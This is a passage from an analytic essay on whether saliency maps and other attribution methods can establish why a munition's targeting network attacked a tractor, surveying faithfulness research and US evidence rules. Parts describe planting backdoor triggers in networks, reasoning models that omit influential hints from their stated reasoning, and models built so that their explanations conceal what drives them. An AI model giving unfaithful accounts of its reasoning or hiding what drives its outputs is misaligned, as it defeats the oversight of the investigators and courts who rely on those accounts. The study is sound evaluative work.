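The same thing happens with real networks. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed with the baseline. They also prove that this happens even with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its brightness, so methods that compute this product, such as Integrated Gradients, rank highest. Adding random noise instead changes the score in proportion to the weight alone, so plain gradients rank highest.

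Insertion gave steadier rankings, but for a bad reason. Picard and colleagues found that methods got 80 per cent of their insertion score while the image was still very unlike the images the network normally handles. The munition's developer never trained its network on a few fragments of a tractor against a black background, so if the score jumps when the engineer restores the drawbar, that may be only because the image now looks more familiar to the network. A blank image is not neutral either. For most of the baselines that Picard and colleagues examined, the network confidently assigned a class to an image containing only the baseline.

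Strange inputs can also make random deletion score better than a real explanation method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a network that detects security flaws in computer code. Deleting the 20 per cent of words that ranked highest on a gradient map lowered the network's score by 72.33 per cent. Deleting the words that ranked highest under Integrated Gradients, which were very different, lowered it by 72.39 per cent. Deleting the same share of words at random lowered it by 88.13 per cent. An expert who testifies that the score collapsed when the highlighted pixels were deleted should therefore have to report what happened when the same number of random pixels were deleted.

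### Retraining after the deletion

Pictures with deleted pixels differ from those the network was trained on, a problem Hooker and colleagues tried to fix in 2019 with a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The engineer computes a map for every picture in the dataset, deletes the highest-ranked pixels from each, and trains a new network on the damaged pictures, so that its training data includes holes. If the maps found the useful pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than one trained on pictures with random holes. According to *Position*, ROAR showed that many popular methods were no better than random at estimating importance, and that the ranking of methods varied by dataset.

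ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the original, so it can reject faithful maps. Suppose the munition's network relied on mud, and its maps correctly highlighted the mud. After the engineer deletes the mud and retrains, the new network may learn to recognise barrels and be just as accurate, in which case the maps would fail the test even though they were right. The shape of a deleted region can also identify the object, since blacking out a gun can leave a gun-shaped patch. Finally, ROAR scores a method over a whole dataset, so even a good score would not establish that the map of a particular frame was faithful.

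### Planting the answer

Another approach is to construct a task for which the correct map is known in advance. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, put two small photographs together, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. Only the espresso determined the label, so a faithful map should highlight only the espresso. In the examples they show, both gradient methods they tested did so. But the network was correct about 77 per cent of the time, so nobody can be sure what it relied on in every picture.

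A test by He and colleagues uses a planted backdoor instead. They trained a network to give a chosen label whenever a small trigger pattern appeared in the picture, and saved copies of the network as it learned. As the trigger gained influence over the output, a faithful explanation method should have placed more of its brightest pixels on the trigger. In one example, the correlation between the two trends was 0.979 for a gradient map and 0.607 for LIME. Because the test deletes nothing, the pictures stay close to those the network trained on. The test assumes that the network learned at least part of the trigger, and a network might respond to only one corner of the pattern.

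An investigator could run a similar test on the munition's network by adding a small white square to half the gun pictures, retraining a copy on them, and checking whether the method finds the square. If it doesn't, the investigator has good reason to distrust the method. Finding the square would be weaker evidence in the method's favor, because a white square is compact and has sharp edges, whereas a shortcut such as mud or low sun may be spread across the whole frame.

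### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test of these maps. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input, and recomputes the map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as the trained network's, the map cannot show what the trained network learned.

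A second test used a new network trained on shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95 per cent of them but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Its maps, too, should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. These maps look appealing because they trace the outlines of objects, but an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces very similar pictures. A crisp outline of the tractor and its trailer might therefore appear even if the munition's network had random weights.

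The signs of Integrated Gradients attributions changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so pixels that had counted for a class could now count against it. But software often displays only the size of each attribution, and in that display the shape of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. An investigator looking at the picture would probably not have noticed that anything was wrong.

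Two later papers dispute how much failing the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld point out that the original photographs usually contained one centred object. Even an untrained network responds more to an object than to an empty background, so its map may resemble the trained network's map because both are accurate. When they used tasks with two objects, or with half an object missing, Guided Backpropagation passed. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, though they do not dispute that a map should depend on the network.

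Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identify two problems with the randomisation test. First, they prove that pure noise does very well on it, because two random maps have nothing in common. This unfairly favours methods with noisy maps, such as plain gradients. Second, randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to grass, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. In some modern networks, connections that skip layers preserve much of the output too. Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients on a test that covered parts of the image, the reverse of the 2018 ranking.

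These criticisms are persuasive against using the check to rank methods. They are weaker as a defense of a map that stays the same after every layer has been randomized, although Yona and Greenfeld's point about single objects still applies to it. The munition's frame is mostly one tractor in a field, so an engineer might learn more by running the check on a frame with several vehicles.

The munition's network is a detector, and fewer people have tested saliency maps of detectors. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) randomised several detectors and found that how much the maps changed depended on the detector as well as the method. With the same method, one detector failed the check. The paper advises repeating the check for every combination of detector and method, so a developer could not answer a challenge by citing a good result from someone else's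 detector.

A related check compares the maps for the network's top class and its runner-up. The munition's network scored the tractor frame for both "self-propelled gun" and "tractor", and an engineer can produce a map for either score. *CASE* (2025) compared the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in the maps for a network's top two classes and found that Grad-CAM often failed to distinguish the classes. If the drawbar is equally bright in both of the munition's maps, its brightness does little to explain why the network scored "self-propelled gun" higher.

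### Readings that no experiment could refute

Even a faithful saliency map needs a person to interpret it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers interpreted such maps for agents (networks trained by reward to play Atari video games). They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver who was then "misunderstood as an enemy". Atrey and colleagues could not see how to refute this claim, because it does not specify what the agent would have done if it had understood the diver correctly.

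Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims themselves by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Experienced agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the map is bright around it, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, moving the tunnel sideways should move the bright patch with it. They moved the bricks, and then the ball and paddle too, but the pattern did not appear at the new position.

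In a maze game called Amidar, the map was bright on the displayed score. Changing the displayed number made the agent play worse, by an amount that depended on the change, but the brightness on the score followed much the same pattern as before. So the map could not have shown which changes would make the agent play worse. Atrey and colleagues had also noticed that enemies seemed brighter on the map when they were near the player, but found no substantial correlation when they measured this over 1,000 frames.

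They recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and experiments to test them. An agent playing a game makes thousands of linked choices, whereas the munition's network scores one frame at a time, so its maps may be easier to interpret. But in both cases someone still has to infer a concept from a bright region. The claim that the network misunderstood the drawbar as a barrel is no more testable than the claim about the diver. The developer's expert could prove a more specific claim wrong, such as that the score falls below 0.85 if the drawbar is removed but stays above 0.85 if a steel pipe of the same size replaces it.

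### When two methods disagree

People who use these methods often get conflicting answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Almost all of them routinely applied several methods to the same output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists considered methods to disagree when they picked different top features, ranked them differently, or gave them opposite signs. They did not count differences in the numbers themselves, since 24 of them considered numbers from different methods incomparable.

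Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

If LIME and Integrated Gradients each highlight five regions of the tractor frame and share two, their agreement is 0.4. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement was common across four datasets and six methods. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This is worrying for a court, because each side can hire an expert who favours a method that supports its case.

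When two explanation methods disagree, they may both be faithful to the network. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods share the same baseline and the same way of altering the image, because otherwise they measure different things. They advise first checking that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. For example, one expert may have divided the frame into pixels and the other into regions. If the disagreement disappears when the experts use the same settings, the court still has to decide which settings fit the question before it.

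Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful to the network either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that these methods agree more. A developer might do this with good intentions, and it could make the network easier to work with. But an inquiry that treated agreement as confirmation would then be relying on a property the developer had trained into the network.

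### Why attributions can leave local behaviour open

The tests so far measure how methods perform on particular networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a more general result about methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's score (or the average baseline score, if there are several baselines). Linearity applies when the model's output is a sum with one function for each feature, f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_p(x_p). A linear method must then give each feature the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model. People often cite both properties as reasons to trust these methods.

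To see the difficulty, imagine a network with one input, the brightness of the drawbar. Its score is 0.1 at the baseline, where the brightness is 0, and 0.9 at the real input, where the brightness is 0.5. With only one feature to receive the credit, completeness forces the attribution to be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Now consider three versions of the network:

- in the first, the score is still rising at 0.5, so a brighter drawbar would score higher;
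- in the second, the score reached 0.9 at a brightness of 0.3 and has been flat since, so a slightly brighter or darker drawbar would make no difference;
- in the third, as in the earlier example of glare, the score has peaked and is now falling.

All three networks get an attribution of 0.8, so an analyst who knows only that number cannot tell which one the munition carried. If the score had also been 0.9 at the baseline, the attribution would be zero, but the score could still rise steeply, stay flat or fall steeply around the real input.

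Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to networks with many features. They fix whatever behaviour they like near the input, then change the function further away, where the baseline is, to give the attribution any value they choose. Because the attribution method is linear, they can do this for one feature without affecting the others. The proof assumes that the feature can vary around its actual value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside that neighbourhood, as a black image normally would. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere, which is true of reasonably sized neural networks but not of purely linear models.

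They express the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as rising and falling:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a falling score, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not mistaking a rising score for a falling one. If an analyst's rule has a sensitivity of at least 80 per cent, its specificity can be at most 20 per cent. Someone who ignored the attribution and said "falling" at random 80 per cent of the time would do equally well.

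This is a statement about guarantees, so attributions could still work on typical networks. Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence that they often don't. They prove that, for a very simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they varied a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. However, the image test varied one pixel at a time, and investigators would care more about something the size of a drawbar, so the image result may be too pessimistic for this purpose.

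Despite the theorem, an attribution of 0.8 correctly describes the difference between the score for the frame and the score for the baseline. But an inquiry rarely needs to compare a tractor with a black rectangle. It needs to establish whether the munition would have spared this tractor if the drawbar had been duller or the sun higher, which depends on the network's behaviour near the actual frame. Plain gradients can show this for small enough changes. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly on altered inputs. They calculate that, if the network's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect dependence on a group of ten pixels with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms.

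### Correlated features and retrained networks

A second impossibility result concerns what happens when a developer trains the same kind of model more than once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. By "complete" they mean that the ranking puts every feature above or below every other, with no ties, which has nothing to do with attributions adding up. (They also describe Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. That is a mistake, since Shapley values have both properties.)

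Suppose mud and gun barrels nearly always appear together in the training pictures. Depending on the random weights it starts from, training produces either a network that relies more on mud or an equally accurate one that relies more on barrels. A faithful ranking must put mud first for one network and barrels first for the other, but a stable ranking must give the same order for both. A complete ranking does not allow ties, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. Caraker and colleagues verified the argument with a computer proof checker and report unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

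A faithful account of one fixed network is still possible. The munition carried a particular set of weights, and there is a fact about whether those weights relied on mud. The result matters more if the developer has lost the weights and offers to retrain the network on the same pictures. The new network might also score the tractor at 0.91, but for a different reason, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of it could be wrong about the one in the munition.

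Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to average the attributions over 25 or more retrained models and accept ties between interchangeable features. That would help show what networks tend to learn from the training pictures. If 20 of the 25 networks relied on mud, the developer could hardly call the shortcut a freak result. But the average describes a group of networks and may not describe any one of them well.

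### The reasons a language model gives

Some systems that assist targeting now include a language model, as Maven reportedly did at the time of the Minab strike. If an analyst asks such a model why it recommended a site, it will generate a fluent answer, but that answer is more text from the same model and may not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation.

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduces two tests for unfaithful explanations. The first inserts a word that changes the model's output, then checks whether the new explanation mentions that word. In one example, a model compared a description of a man in a black suit with the sentence "A tall person in a suit" and judged that the description neither supported nor contradicted the sentence. When "suit" was changed to "blue suit", the model correctly found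 a contradiction, but its explanation, "a man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color. The second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same output as before.

The first test found unfaithful explanations in up to 59 per cent of cases and the second in up to 40 per cent, depending on the model and dataset. Each test detects only one kind of failure, so these figures are not overall rates of unfaithfulness. An inserted word might also change the output indirectly, by making the model rely on another part of the sentence. The models tested were very small by current standards.

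Larger models that write out their reasoning before answering have a similar problem. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and selected the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. The students in Kovite's detergent example made similar omissions. Both models are now well out of date, so an inquiry would need to repeat the experiment on the version the army was using.

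Suppose a model recommends striking a building, with recent vehicle movements as the stated reason, but its input also included a ten-year-old database entry listing the building as a barracks. Investigators could delete the entry and run the model again, several times if its output varies. If the recommendation disappears, it depended on the entry, and the stated reason was at best incomplete. The stated reason is still useful evidence about the analyst, who saw it on screen before the strike. It helps establish what the analyst knew and whether approving the target was reasonable.

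Evidence from 2026 suggests that retraining a language model can make explanations of it less faithful without changing its accuracy. El Kacemi and colleagues studied LegalBERT, a small model that reads judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and predicts which rights the applicants said had been violated. They used SHAP to rank the words in each judgment by their influence on the prediction. They then added a training penalty meant to reduce stereotyping, and tested whether the top-ranked words were enough to reproduce the model's prediction. With the penalty, the top-ranked words did this less well in all five training runs, although the model was just as accurate. A scrambled version of the penalty had the same effect. An army that validated its explanation tool on one version of a model could not assume that the tool would work equally well after an update, even if accuracy had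 not changed.

### A defence from medicine

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that post-hoc explanations can be useful even though they only approximate a network's reasoning. It responds to critics who regard them as worthless or worse, given the many failures on record. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and doctors rely on their colleagues' explanations even though these often fail to match how the colleagues reached a diagnosis.

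Hatherley and colleagues' best evidence is that explanations help people in practice. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the network's output. The maps helped them follow the network when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge experiments in which explanations increased automation bias or made teams of people and AI perform worse, and they concede that explanations may not reliably reveal when a network depends on a spurious correlation.

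This defence carries over quite well to analysts who review targets. If heatmaps helped them reject mistaken nominations, an army might be at fault for not providing any, and the maps would not need to be perfectly faithful to be useful. Somebody would have to test this with analysts and targets, since the 4.7-point result on chest X-rays may not hold for artillery. But the argument suits review before a strike, when what matters is whether people make better decisions on average.

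An inquiry into the tractor strike has to find out what caused one score, not improve an average over many cases, and it can't order another scan to check whether the map was misleading. The concession about spurious correlations is especially damaging here, because the driver's family would be trying to prove that the network relied on a shortcut such as mud.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, and add in a footnote that a good justification need not be the actual reason. Their example is a manager who cites lack of money when turning down a project but is really motivated by fear of losing influence. Lack of money is still a good reason to turn it down. A patient may be content with a well-justified treatment, regardless of what happened inside the network. But an investigator who accepted the manager's answer would not learn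 why the project was turned down.

Their most useful recommendation for an inquiry is to combine post-hoc explanations with what Theunissen and Browning call institutional explanations, which cover who designed the system, what the designers did to avoid bias, how they worked with its users, and why anyone should trust them. The recommendation also covers information about the training data, the system's reliability and its known weaknesses, which an inquiry into fault needs in any case.

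## Explanations supplied by a party to the dispute

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that the usefulness of post-hoc explanations depends on whether the parties share the same interests. When a radiologist consults a saliency map, the software company and the hospital both want the lesion found. After the tractor strike, however, the company that computes the heatmap may have to pay damages if it highlights the wrong region.

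A setting is cooperative if the people who give and receive an explanation share a goal, as when engineers debug a model or a company develops a skin cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial setting, their interests conflict. The standard example is a bank that has to explain a loan refusal to a customer who may want to challenge it. The bank has no incentive to reveal how its model works and has good reason to give an explanation that nobody can contest.

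The same company can produce explanations in both cooperative and adversarial settings. If the manufacturer's engineers made heatmaps the day after the strike to fix the network, they had every reason to get them right. A heatmap that the company's lawyers commissioned a year later deserves more suspicion, so an inquiry should ask for the early ones. Bordt and colleagues point out that someone who will have to give many explanations loses trust by giving a false one. That might keep the manufacturer honest with an army that buys from it every year, but that incentive is weaker with the driver's family, who will deal with the company only once.

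### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

1. A complex model contains no unique true reason for its output.
2. Several methods of explaining the output are defensible, and they give different explanations.
3. The provider of the explanation chooses among them.

If the provider also has something to lose, it can pick an explanation that suits it, and the recipient will struggle to show that the explanation is wrong.

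There are facts about why the tractor scored 0.91, such as whether the score would have stayed above 0.85 without the drawbar. The claim that no unique true reason exists is too strong if it means that there are no such facts, but it is right about dividing up the credit. In the tractor example with black rectangles, the object alone added 0.25 to the score, the background alone added 0.35, and the two together added 0.81. The remaining 0.21 appears only when both are visible, and no measurement can establish which of them it belongs to.

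Shapley values split the 0.21 equally, which leaves the background ahead. The manufacturer's expert could instead reveal the background first and then the object, with the plausible justification that a vehicle always appears against some background. The object would then get 0.46 and the background 0.35, reversing the ranking without changing the network, the frame or even the baseline.

An explanation is also limited to the data the model received, which is a problem even when the parties are cooperating. Bordt and colleagues imagine a disease caused by smoking and a diagnostic model whose data include age and blood pressure but not smoking. An explanation of its output might name age, but no explanation method would name smoking.

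### Four explanations of one income prediction

Bordt and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to show how far defensible explanation methods can diverge. The model used 12 features, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and it was right 87 per cent of the time. They then explained its prediction for one person with LIME, two versions of SHAP, and DiCE, a counterfactual method.

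The four charts differ markedly. Age contributed strongly to the prediction in one of the SHAP charts, while capital gains contributed most in the DiCE chart. A lender that had used this prediction to refuse a loan and was worried about an age discrimination claim could choose to send the DiCE chart.

Bordt and colleagues agree that the four methods measure different things and should not be expected to match. They argue that this matters because a provider can present any of the four as the explanation. They selected this person as an illustration, but from the first six in their test data, and they published the charts for all six. They also accept that two methods may nearly agree about one person and completely disagree about another.

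Choosing a single method would not remove the discretion. On a German credit-risk dataset, one counterfactual method could produce more than 100 different explanations for each applicant. These experiments used tables with a few dozen features at most, so they do not measure how much discretion an image allows. But the munition's frame contains about 1.2 million numbers, and the two engineers, using black and blurred rectangles, have already reached opposite conclusions about it.

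### Who holds the munition's model

Bordt and colleagues treat the developer of a system and the organisation that uses it as a single party because their interests typically align. Those interests may diverge after a strike. Suppose the network targeted a vehicle with a long steel drawbar. The manufacturer, which has the weights and the training pictures, would prefer a heatmap showing that the drawbar influenced the decision, since anyone might mistake a drawbar for a gun barrel in low sun. A heatmap highlighting the mud would be worse for the manufacturer, because it chose the pictures from which the network learned to rely on mud.

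The army may have its own copy of the network, along with the mission recording. Its lawyers would probably welcome an explanation based on the mud, because they could present it as a weakness that the manufacturer had not disclosed. The state might prefer a third account, in which a cracked lens blurred the tractor, because a broken part may excuse it where a bad design would not. If the state also hopes to export the munition, it has the same reasons as the manufacturer to defend the design. The state can also classify the evidence. The driver's family usually has neither the network nor the recording.

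Rivalry between the manufacturer and the army could help the inquiry, since each could rerun the other's analysis and point out what it omitted. But the two might also agree on the low sun as the explanation, because it embarrasses neither of them, and the family would have no way to check.

Whoever computes the explanation has to make at least these choices:

- the method, such as occlusion, LIME or Shapley values;
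- its settings, such as how finely to divide the frame and which altered copies count as close to the original;
- the baseline, such as black or blurred rectangles;
- the comparison data, if the method compares the frame with other pictures instead of a blank one.

The choice of comparison data can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Bordt and colleagues give a toy example with two groups of people, in which SHAP explains the model's output for a member of one group. Comparing this person with the whole population instead of their own group moves almost all the attribution from one feature to the other.

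The same thing could happen with the tractor. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that a long thin bar anywhere in the frame adds 2.0 to the raw score for "self-propelled gun" and churned mud adds 1.5. The tractor frame contains both, so this version of SHAP gives each feature

attribution = effect × (1 − share of comparison pictures that contain the feature)

The manufacturer compares the frame with pictures from the test range, of which 10 per cent contain a long bar and 90 per cent contain mud. On that comparison, the drawbar scores 1.8 (2.0 × 0.9) and the mud scores 0.15 (1.5 × 0.1). The family's expert compares the frame with pictures of other trailers on farmland, of which 80 per cent contain a visible bar and 10 per cent contain mud. The drawbar then scores 0.4 and the mud 1.35. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the army accepted the weapon on the basis of the test range,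 and the family's expert can truthfully say that the comparison with other trailers helps explain why the munition attacked this one.

An expert can also try many combinations of method and settings and present only one result. If four methods with five settings each produce 20 maps, and each map independently has a one in ten chance of favouring the client, the chance of at least one favourable map is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. Related methods tend to produce related maps, so the real chance would be lower, but a court that sees one map cannot tell how many others the expert discarded.

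### Models whose explanations mislead

Some developers might go beyond choosing favorable explanations and design a model to give misleading ones. Researchers have built models whose explanations hide what drives their outputs, so a reassuring explanation does not prove that a model lacks a feature its maker would want to conceal. A manufacturer would have to design a munition's model this way before the munition exploded, and a contract that made good-looking explanations a condition of purchase could give it a motive.

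An explanation can be uninformative even when the party supplying it is honest. Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier to diagnose breast cancer and another of the same kind on random labels. The first was 96 per cent accurate and the second 36 per cent, but their SHAP explanations were hard to tell apart.

### An independent examiner

A court could appoint an independent examiner to compute the explanation instead of the parties. It could give the examiner the model's weights and fix the method, settings, baseline and comparison data before anyone produces a map.

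This would solve much of the problem. The examiner could not discard 19 maps and keep the twentieth. If the army had recorded a digital fingerprint of the weights before launch, the examiner could confirm that the map came from the network in the munition, not a later version. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner with the source code could verify that the explanation software was properly written and sensibly configured, and that reviewing the code could in principle reveal some kinds of deliberate manipulation.

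But fixing a protocol in advance doesn't stop a party from favouring its own case if that party has already seen the results. The manufacturer has had the weights all along, so it can run every combination privately, discover that blurring favours its case, and then argue for blurring on scientific grounds while the court is drafting the protocol. The army could prevent this only by writing the protocol into the purchase contract, before there is a strike to explain.

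Even a protocol that nobody has manipulated must specify a baseline, and no single baseline is correct. The examiner could use both black rectangles and blurring and report both results. In the tractor example the two results conflict, so the examiner should report that the maps do not settle whether the network relied more on the mud or the vehicle. That neutral finding helps the manufacturer if the family has to prove that the network relied on the mud.

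The examiner would also need considerable staff and money to rerun or retrain a system that a large team developed. Bordt and colleagues ask how an examiner could object to a developer's choice of network when it performs well on the developer's own data. On a diabetes dataset, two quite different models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient.

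They advise an examiner who can send inputs to the model to ignore the supplied explanations and test the model directly, even if the examiner can see only its outputs and not its weights. They concede that some of these tests may resemble explanation methods, but what matters to them is that the examiner designs and runs the tests. The advice seems right about a map from the manufacturer, which adds nothing that the examiner could not check independently. It leaves open whether the examiner's own maps might suggest what to test.

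### Heatmaps as expert evidence

In an American federal court, expert testimony based on a heatmap would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added this standard of proof to the text of the rule. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts had been letting juries weigh these requirements instead of first deciding whether they were met.

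Courts commonly start from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow when judging whether a method is reliable. Its factors include whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, peer review, and general acceptance among the relevant scientists. A judge may weigh these factors flexibly, and no single one is decisive.

The error rate is the hardest requirement for a heatmap to meet, because measuring one requires cases with a known answer. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, created such cases by planting shortcuts. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to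 pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how many switched class. They required more than 85 per cent to switch for a network that relied on the shortcut and less than 10 per cent for a normal one.

Attribution maps could detect the tag and the stripes if the analyst already knew what to look for, but were less effective for the blur. They could also wrongly indicate that a normal network relied on the shortcut. None of the methods reliably exposed a shortcut that the analyst did not already suspect.

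Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only the classifier's predictions. No explanation method helped people detect the shortcut if they hadn't been warned about it. Among those who had been warned, only concept activation helped, and only when the shortcut was visible.

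These results show that a drawbar that looks bright on an attribution map could be a false alarm, and that an examiner who uses such maps to look for unsuspected shortcuts may miss them. They do not give a judge a usable error rate for the tractor case. For the attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps looked, not how often an expert would reach a false conclusion, and a hospital tag is much more clearly defined than mud. The manufacturer's expert would need to run a similar experiment on the munition's own network. The researchers found out what each network relied on by changing the pictures, and a judge might ask why the expert had not done the same with the drawbar.

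Peer review is easier to show but does not prove much, because reviewed papers describe both the popular explanation methods and their failures. A paper can establish a method's mathematical properties, but that does not mean an expert can use the method to prove why a munition attacked a tractor.

Engineers widely use these methods, but mostly for debugging, and the data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study had no agreed way to choose between conflicting results. Such use does not amount to general acceptance of a single map as proof of why a network made a decision. A judge could sensibly let the expert testify that blacking out the background lowered the score from 0.91 to 0.35, but exclude the further opinion that the munition attacked because of the mud.

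### The proposed rule on machine-generated evidence

Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. It does not clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but does not know how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would impose the same reliability requirements on such output. Judge Richard Sullivan, then a member of the federal committee that drafts evidence rules, supported a new rule in 2024. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* reports that he was concerned that a system might be reliable but escape the usual Daubert analysis because no witness could explain it.

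The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August until February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad, so the revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence". The revision would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a court accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

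It is unclear whether a heatmap would count as a product of artificial intelligence. The draft defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. LIME's surrogate model makes predictions, while a gradient map only shows how sensitive the network's score is to each pixel. If the rule covered heatmaps, the manufacturer could not avoid scrutiny by having a technician present one to the jury.

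Under the draft's accompanying note, if nobody can explain how a process reached its result, a court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. The party offering the evidence can make up for the lack of an explanation by calling an expert to describe how the system was trained and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The note would also have courts consider whether those studies resemble the case at hand, whether someone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether opponents and independent evaluators have access to the system.

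Proposed Rule 707 is not law, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to recommend action on it and to consult technology experts first, Furman reports. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October, partly to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. An expert who presents a heatmap in court must still satisfy Rule 702.

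## Telling a design defect from misuse

Suppose a judge admits as evidence a heatmap of the image of the tractor that is brightest on the churned mud around the wheels. The driver's family would say this shows a design defect, because the developer trained the network on pictures that let it recognise guns by the mud beneath them. The developer would reply that it never cleared the munition for ploughed fields and that the army misused it. The heatmap fits both accounts, so it doesn't settle whether the developer or the army was at fault.

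The family's account has precedents, because explanation methods have been most successful at finding shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues recount that LIME's inventors used it to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a prominent case from 2019, in which a heatmap of a horse picture highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was unevenly distributed between the horse pictures and the car pictures, so a network could use it to tell them apart without relying on the animal.

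### Recognising vehicles by the ground around them

The best-documented military shortcut is in MSTAR, the public set of radar images of ten vehicle types. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, trained eight networks on it, and each recognised between 93 and 98 per cent of the test images. They then divided the images into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, meaning the echoes from the surrounding ground. They computed a Shapley value for each region and turned it into a share:

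share of clutter = Shapley value of clutter / sum of the three values, ignoring minus signs

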